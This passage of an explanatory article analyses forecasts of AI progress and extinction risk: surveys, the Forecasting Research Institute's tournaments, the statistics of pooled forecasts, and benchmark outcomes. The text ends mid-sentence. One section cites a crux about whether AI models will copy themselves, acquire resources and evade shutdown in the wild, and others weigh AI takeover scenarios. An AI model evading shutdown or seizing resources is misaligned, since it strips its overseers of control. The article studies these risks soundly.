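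The public expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do and thinks a serious accident or attack less likely, but is still less optimistic about AI's overall effect. These views can fit together, because someone who doubts that AI will become very powerful has less reason to expect either disaster or cures and prosperity from it. Experts and superforecasters give similar dates for AGI, with medians of 2050 and 2047 respectively if it arrives this century.

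The middle row covers events far smaller than a global catastrophe. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians in two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very low starting point.

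The 10% in the last column is easy to confuse with the median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey. The panel's figure applies only if progress is rapid, and it excludes a takeover that kills nobody. An expert who agrees with both 2100 medians, and who thinks the risk under moderate progress lies between them, has an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely that expert thinks rapid progress is.

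### Doubt and disagreement

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

If expert *i* has a forecast with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ*², the variance of the pooled forecast is

$$\text{total variance} = \text{mean of } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of } \mu_i$$

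If one expert expects a milestone in 2035 and another expects it in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, the average of their variances is 25. Each central date is five years from the average of 2040, so the variance between the dates is also 25. The total variance is 50, which gives a standard deviation of about seven years.

A journalist who interviews only one of these two experts will hear a range about 30% too narrow, even if that expert is honest about their own uncertainty. If the two agreed on 2040, half of the variance would remain, because each would still be unsure.

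Experts disagree widely even about events that are fairly easy to define. In 2025 the panel forecast whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%, but Sarma and colleagues point out that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

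### Users who see the current number

Metaculus and the betting markets have no list of people they invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare those who answered with those who didn't. Users choose their own questions, so someone who thinks talk of human extinction by AI is silly will probably forecast an election instead, while someone who often thinks about AI may update their forecast every week. A trader on Kalshi also needs spare money. Manifold removes that barrier by letting people bet with play money, but this also reduces the penalty for being wrong.

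Self-selection can improve accuracy because people tend to forecast on questions they believe they know something about, and a market pays them if they are right. A random sample of the population would include many people with no information. But the result can't be described as the view of any group beyond the site's users, who may change from month to month.

Users can also usually see the current community prediction or market price before they enter their own forecast, although Metaculus hides the prediction on some questions at first. If a thousand people say 5% and a newcomer's first guess is 40%, it makes sense for the newcomer to wonder what the others know and adjust. But the adjusted forecast then goes into the same aggregate as though it were independent.

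Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this effect in 2011 with students who answered factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. When the students could see each other's estimates and revise their own, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. The researchers could check accuracy because the questions had known answers. They could not do so for a question about extinction, where the same convergence would look like growing agreement.

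### How many opinions are there really?

How much this copying costs depends on how strongly the forecasters' errors are correlated.

Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes an error with variance *σ*², and any two of their errors have the correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error adds up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then divides by *n*²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

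With more forecasters, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero. The first term, *ρ*, stays where it is. Setting the result equal to *σ*²/*n*_eff gives the number of forecasters with *unrelated* errors who would do equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Forecasters | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
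| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,489 | 1,489 | 94 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed ten, so going from 100 forecasters to 1,489 adds almost nothing. A small survey of people with different sources of information could easily be more informative than a large survey of people who read the same blogs.

It doesn't take much copying to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose everyone gives a weight *c* to a figure they have all seen and 1 − *c* to their own independent judgement, and that the shared figure is about as reliable as one person's judgement. The correlation between their errors is then

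$$\rho = \frac{c^2}{c^2+(1-c)^2}$$

For *c* = 25%, this is 0.0625 ÷ 0.625 = 0.1. If each forecaster gives the published number a quarter of the weight in their answer, 1,489 forecasts are about as informative as ten independent ones. Copying the shared figure does less harm if it is very accurate, but then the accuracy comes more from that figure than from the crowd.

Survey respondents don't see each other's answers while answering, but AI Impacts has included links to its past surveys in its invitations. The linked pages prominently show dates for AI milestones and give little space to extinction, so a respondent who followed a link could have seen the previous milestone forecasts before making new ones.

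The correlation between respondents' errors, *ρ*, matters when someone treats the average answer as an estimate of the danger itself. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what researchers think, because all 1,489 answers count as opinions, including those adopted from others. Nobody can measure *ρ* for forecasts of extinction, because that would require knowing the errors.

### "Likely" in an opinion poll

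Polls of the public usually offer answers in words instead of percentages. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

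The 53% is a share of people and is compatible with almost any average probability. If the 53% think the chance is 90% and the rest think it is 40%, the average is 66.5%. If "somewhat likely" means 10% to the 53% and the rest think the chance is 0.1%, the average is 5.3%. The question, as reported, also had no deadline, so one person may have been thinking of the next decade and another of the next thousand years.

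When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for percentages, the median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, which suggests that verbal answers such as "likely" stand for fairly low numbers. The samples and years differ, and opinion may have shifted since, but it would be rash to assume that most Americans who choose "likely" think the chance of extinction is at least 50%.

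Headlines can also go beyond what a poll found. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll which, according to the article's summary, shows that most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity. A person can believe this could happen, put the chance at 1%, and not be terrified.

Different samples of the public can also give different answers. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts, according to Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute asked nearly the same question a year later. Its experts gave almost the same answer as Pew's (57.5%), but 42% of its public sample expected a positive effect. Different answer options may explain part of this gap, and so may the kind of person who agrees to fill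 in long forecasting questionnaires.

### Why the median is not a consensus

Kauk notes that researchers' answers to the extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey ranged from 0% to 100%. The median is the middle of those answers, but that doesn't mean many people gave it. If 49 people say 1%, two say 10% and 49 say 90%, the median is 10%, the same as if all hundred had said 10%.

The real answers are less polarised than that, but they are widely spread. In 2024, 49% of respondents gave figures below 10%, 26% gave figures of 25% or above, and the remaining quarter fell in between. At least three quarters therefore gave a figure other than 10%. A researcher who answered 0.1% and one who answered 60% both contributed to the median, though both would say it is badly wrong.

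Respondents were also split on what should happen next. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the following five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. They agreed far more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted more of. Reporters looking for something close to a consensus among AI researchers would do much better to cite that figure than the 10%.

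Many researchers are also individually uncertain whether AI will turn out well or badly, and sorting them into "doomers" and their opponents hides most of that uncertainty. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

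A researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry more about other problems, such as deepfakes. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI helping to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

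Grace argues that the surveys are useful mainly for answering the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Counting the worried researchers answers that claim better than taking a median, and it requires no assumption about people who didn't respond. In December 2024, about 760 published AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and about 390 of them put it at 25% or more.

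## Why do experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, hoping that debate would bring their estimates closer. Four months later, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was still six times the superforecasters'.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 33 worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, and 15 studied long-run dangers in general.

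The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts and wrote down their reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters to compare and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, experts and superforecasters argued with each other in mixed teams. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

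The institute offered money for accurate forecasts up to 2030. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. It also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

A catastrophe in these questions kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes a fall in population to below 5,000. The AI rows use the answers of the AI experts only:

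| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every danger, but AI contributed most to the gap. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts of extinction was almost as large for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%) as for AI, but the difference was less than half a percentage point. Metaculus users gave 1.9% on a similar question about extinction from AI, between the two groups' figures.

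The ratio of experts' to superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from AI shrinks as the deadline gets later. It is 200 for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. AI experts then put the probability of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, and superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. Moving the deadline back a century reduced the ratio from 6 to 2.3, so part of the disagreement seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous.

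### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if participants mostly looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will be embarrassed by the outcome for decades. They point out as evidence that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

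The disagreement may also have more mundane explanations. Experts dropped out more often (51%) than superforecasters (19%). Participants recalled that everyone had already been working for months by the time the two groups met, and that posting in the forum was optional. Some also doubted that people change their minds about such a complicated subject in comment threads.

Drop-out also makes the medians hard to interpret. The AI medians include forecasts from about 30 of the 32 AI experts, so unless nearly all the experts who dropped out came from other fields, some of those forecasts came from people who never heard the superforecasters' case. The tournament is good evidence that a long written exercise won't produce agreement, but much weaker evidence that a proper conversation wouldn't.

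### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute tried that conversation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 22 participants because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and argued well for that forecast.

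The team sought eleven "concerned" participants who were likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Because the team selected for a gap between the groups, that gap can't show how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

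Participants engaged much more this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone had a video call with somebody from the other side every two weeks. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything a sceptic had told them.

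An "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A permanent takeover by AI that left billions of people alive would not count. This strict definition explains only some of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

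### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael had the median result on this question among all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant:

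| | Chance of that finding | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR makes the finding, the gap grows to 30.3 points, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2. The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

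$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, estimate that the best available question would narrow the 23-point gap by about 5%, or 1.2 points.

Even this modest convergence depends on whose probability is used. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because someone with coherent forecasts who expected new evidence to lower their estimate on average would already have lowered it. Yael will move towards Blake on average only if Blake is closer to the truth about what METR will find.

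The sceptics started so low that they could expect their forecasts to change only slightly on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher. But a surprising result could still change their forecasts a lot, and the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR made the finding.

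Whether the US economy grows by 4% a year and whether the government requires testing before release made no difference to the median person on either side, though both are popular talking points. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate, so this question was likely to leave the groups further apart.

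These conditional answers are unstable. The concerned participants considered a scenario in which AI kills people in two incidents, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17%, below where they had started, when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question.

### A thousand years

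The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers extended the deadline and widened the list of bad outcomes. The new list covered outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
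| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the published totals, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The bad outcomes here include a miserable but living population, so the two groups don't necessarily agree about extinction. Also, nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years. Still, the pattern fits the shrinking ratio in the tournament. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). They disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said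 "never".

The sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly, and they saw a fair chance that society would decide not to use powerful AI widely. Many of them still took the risk seriously, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

### Where the gap comes from

One explanation is that people who study a danger do so because it already worries them. In the tournament, 42% of experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every danger, which would be expected if each field attracts the people most worried about it. The strongest believers in AI risk overestimated everyone else's concern, which would make sense if they spend their time with each other.

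Self-selection can't fully explain the disagreement, though. AI Impacts invited AI researchers regardless of their interest in the risk, and the median answer in its 2023 survey was 5%, on a broader question with no deadline. The tournament's AI experts, at 3%, don't seem unusually worried by comparison. Someone's reasons for taking up a subject also don't show that they are wrong about it. Superforecasters were selected too, for their accuracy on questions that typically stayed open for months, a period over which it is often right to forecast that nothing dramatic will happen.

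Another explanation is reliance on base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the simplest rule for an event that has never happened gives a risk of about 1 in 3,000 per century. The concerned group also had a base rate, but from a different set of cases. When humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often this happened. The choice of comparison depends on whether advanced AI is more like another new technology or a new species, and history can't settle that.

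Some readers attributed the disagreement mainly to unequal knowledge of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely met the arguments for AI risk before and needed more than a couple of months to absorb them. The 2023 project was partly a test of this. The sceptics read a long introduction to the case for concern, and most questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. At the end, both sides could summarise most of each other's arguments, but their forecasts had hardly changed.

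This is evidence against ignorance of the arguments as the main cause of the disagreement. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the other side left out its first point, that *survival* requires many things to go right. Some sceptics also said they were out of their depth on technical questions. Still, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts did no better overall than superforecasters on the tournament's short-range questions.

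The sceptics and the concerned group differed over which outcome needs explaining. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success", meaning that people survive unless a whole series of things goes wrong, and the concerned group's "default-failure", meaning that people die unless a whole series of things goes right. Each approach makes its own default look more likely, because multiplying probabilities produces a smaller one. If extinction takes five independent steps with a 25% chance each, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival takes three independent successes with a 93% chance each, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. None of these inputs looks unreasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' medians.

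Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One commenter argued that, given history, the burden of proof falls on the concerned side, which is why its case needs so many steps of theory. Someone replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is evidence against it. That point is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the sceptics themselves put a 90% chance on AI outperforming people in almost every economically relevant field, and humanity has no precedent for living alongside such AI.

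Of these explanations, the different defaults fit the evidence best. They explain why the groups could understand most of each other's arguments and agree that powerful AI was coming, while their forecasts still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Self-selection may help explain why AI safety researchers and superforecasters have different defaults, but neither project tested that.

### When two camps share one median

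A single combined forecast from such a group depends heavily on who is invited. If every expert on a panel of 22 said 20% and every sceptic said 0.12%, the average would rise with the number of experts on the panel.

| Panel | Median | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 experts, 10 sceptics | 20% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| 11 of each | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 experts, 12 sceptics | 0.12% | 9.2% | 1.3% |

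On a panel of 12 experts and 10 sceptics, the two middle answers are both 20%, so the median is 20%. If two sceptics replace two of the experts, the median falls to 0.12%, a factor of 167, although nobody has changed their mind. With 11 of each, the median is 10.1%, the average of the two middle answers, which nobody on the panel believes is the right figure.

The median resists extreme answers, but that doesn't help when no answers fall in the middle of the range. The other two rules change less, though they also give numbers far from anyone's opinion. A larger panel with the same proportions would have the same problem, however precise its median looked.

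Answers within real groups vary more, which makes the jump less abrupt. At the end of the 2023 project, the sceptics' answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The median of all 22 would have been 2.2%, halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned group's lowest. The other 20 answers would have affected it only by being above or below it. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI, so a pooled median would have mostly reflected the superforecasters' views. The institute published the groups' medians separately.

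## How accurate have crowd forecasts about AI been?

The 2022 tournament is best known for its forecasts about 2100, but the participants also answered short-range questions, and by mid-2025 it was possible to mark 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred:

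| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad question, the Brier penalty is 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, when the worst possible is 1.

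Even so, the experts were no more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. This may be partly because the experts expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

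Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, a large gain over a low baseline. Individuals easily beat a sample of educated members of the public but did worse than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median forecast may have been slightly better than the first rule, but there was no sign that it beat the second. The institute explains that the rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

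The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction.

A weak correlation could still exist, because luck has a large effect on a score based on 38 questions. If a share *R* of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

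$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

If *R* is 10%, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations that large. For now, neither forecasters who are worried about extinction nor those who aren't can cite their record on short-range questions as support for their view.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

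AI has already exceeded several forecasts that the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made for later years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the panel and elsewhere, including his own, with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

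The clearest case of forecasters underestimating AI progress is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd reports that AI scored 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025.

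The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, though sources differ on how much. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a top score of 53% by the end of 2025.

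Both figures could be right for different models or problems, because the benchmark's problem set changes over time. A reader's comment under the institute's post mentions a set of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would match eight out of 15, so another system may have done better on a set of the same size, though neither source confirms this. With 15 problems, each one changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so the exact size of the forecast error means little. Even the lower figure is more than twice the forecast for 2026.

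The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon was closer. The time horizon is the length of the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

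Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. By the institute's figures, the May result had passed the public's forecast but not those of the other two groups. Those forecasts still look low, because more than seven months of the year remained. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, and a single new entry had already doubled the record. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

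Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd says it was already $100 billion by July. His own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by December, is the only one he thinks may prove too high.

Some apparent forecasting errors come partly from out-of-date starting figures. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the panel's survey gave respondents a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, and a later estimate for that period is about 4.1%. If these figures measure the same thing, forecasters expected the share to double when it rose by only about 40%, so they overestimated its growth even though their forecast for 2025 was too low.

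The most dramatic miss may turn out to be on a famous mathematics problem. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the researchers' median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one, on the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have not yet fully validated it, and Todd expects that this could take several years. If it is correct, it will count as a success by 2040, which the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance. That forecast would score fairly well, with a Brier penalty of 0.16. Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 would score much worse.

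### A crowd that got 2025 roughly right

Not every crowd was too slow. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, whom it had recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
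| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. SWE-bench scores rose less than forecasters expected, and Cybench scores rose much more. Some forecasters had thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because these would draw attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack.

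The revenue forecast was again far too low, and the starting figure, which was several months old, explains only part of the error. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which from that base would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

These forecasters were unusual. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A group that tends to expect rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress, so one good year doesn't show that it is generally more accurate. Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

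Extending a trend, a method nobody in the tournament beat, also requires judgement about which trend to extend. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%. The two rises are almost equal on the log-odds scale. If the FrontierMath score began 2025 at 2% and ended it at 40.7%, a straight line on that scale reaches 96% by the end of 2026. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting score to 24% around the time of the survey, and a line from there reaches only 60%. Todd had a similar problem in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often forecast a midpoint between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but AI progress followed the faster trend.

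### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have made the boldest predictions, and some have already failed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quotes official advice that his company, Anthropic, gave the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, so that forecast is nearly due.

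AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had graded five prominent predictions by August 2026. It counts four as missed, including Musk's, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, came true. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so a score of one in five is weak evidence of how often company leaders are right.

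Todd judges the leaders less harshly. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year would hardly matter for a forecast about 2035. But 18 months is also three times as long as promised, and if delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, something predicted in ten years could take thirty.

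The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a rapid path to superintelligence, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had promoted the scenario, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as it described. At that pace, something the scenario places 12 months ahead takes about 18 months. The estimate depends on how the predictions are combined, and counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75% in a preliminary update. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

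Todd says most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes between predictions that AI will improve quickly and predictions that it will transform the world. He thinks the first have clearly come true, but asks of the second, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" The forecasters deserve some credit, but predicting little economic change over 18 months is usually safe.

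Forecasts from an older survey of 352 AI researchers were also reasonably accurate. Six years after the survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked its forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. The recent misses therefore don't show that AI researchers always underestimate how fast AI will progress.

### One surprise or many?

Forecasters who underestimated AI on four benchmarks may have made the same mistake each time. A better model tends to score higher on every benchmark, so a forecaster who underestimates the next model will usually underestimate all its scores. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld are "quite correlated" with those on the other three benchmarks in the 2025 survey, perhaps because all five partly measure one general capability.

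How bad the tournament results look depends greatly on whether the four results are treated as independent. If they are, multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a 0.003% chance of all four, or about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' give 0.2%, or about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if any AI able to win olympiad gold would certainly have reached the other three scores as well, the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

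If the results are independent, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If only the gold medal counts, the ratio falls to 3.7 to 1, a lead small enough that the results of a few other questions could reverse it.

Even well-calibrated forecasters will often miss in the same direction several times at once. Suppose the surprise on benchmark *i*, meaning the result minus the median forecast, has a part *C* that all the benchmarks share and a part *Eᵢ* of its own:

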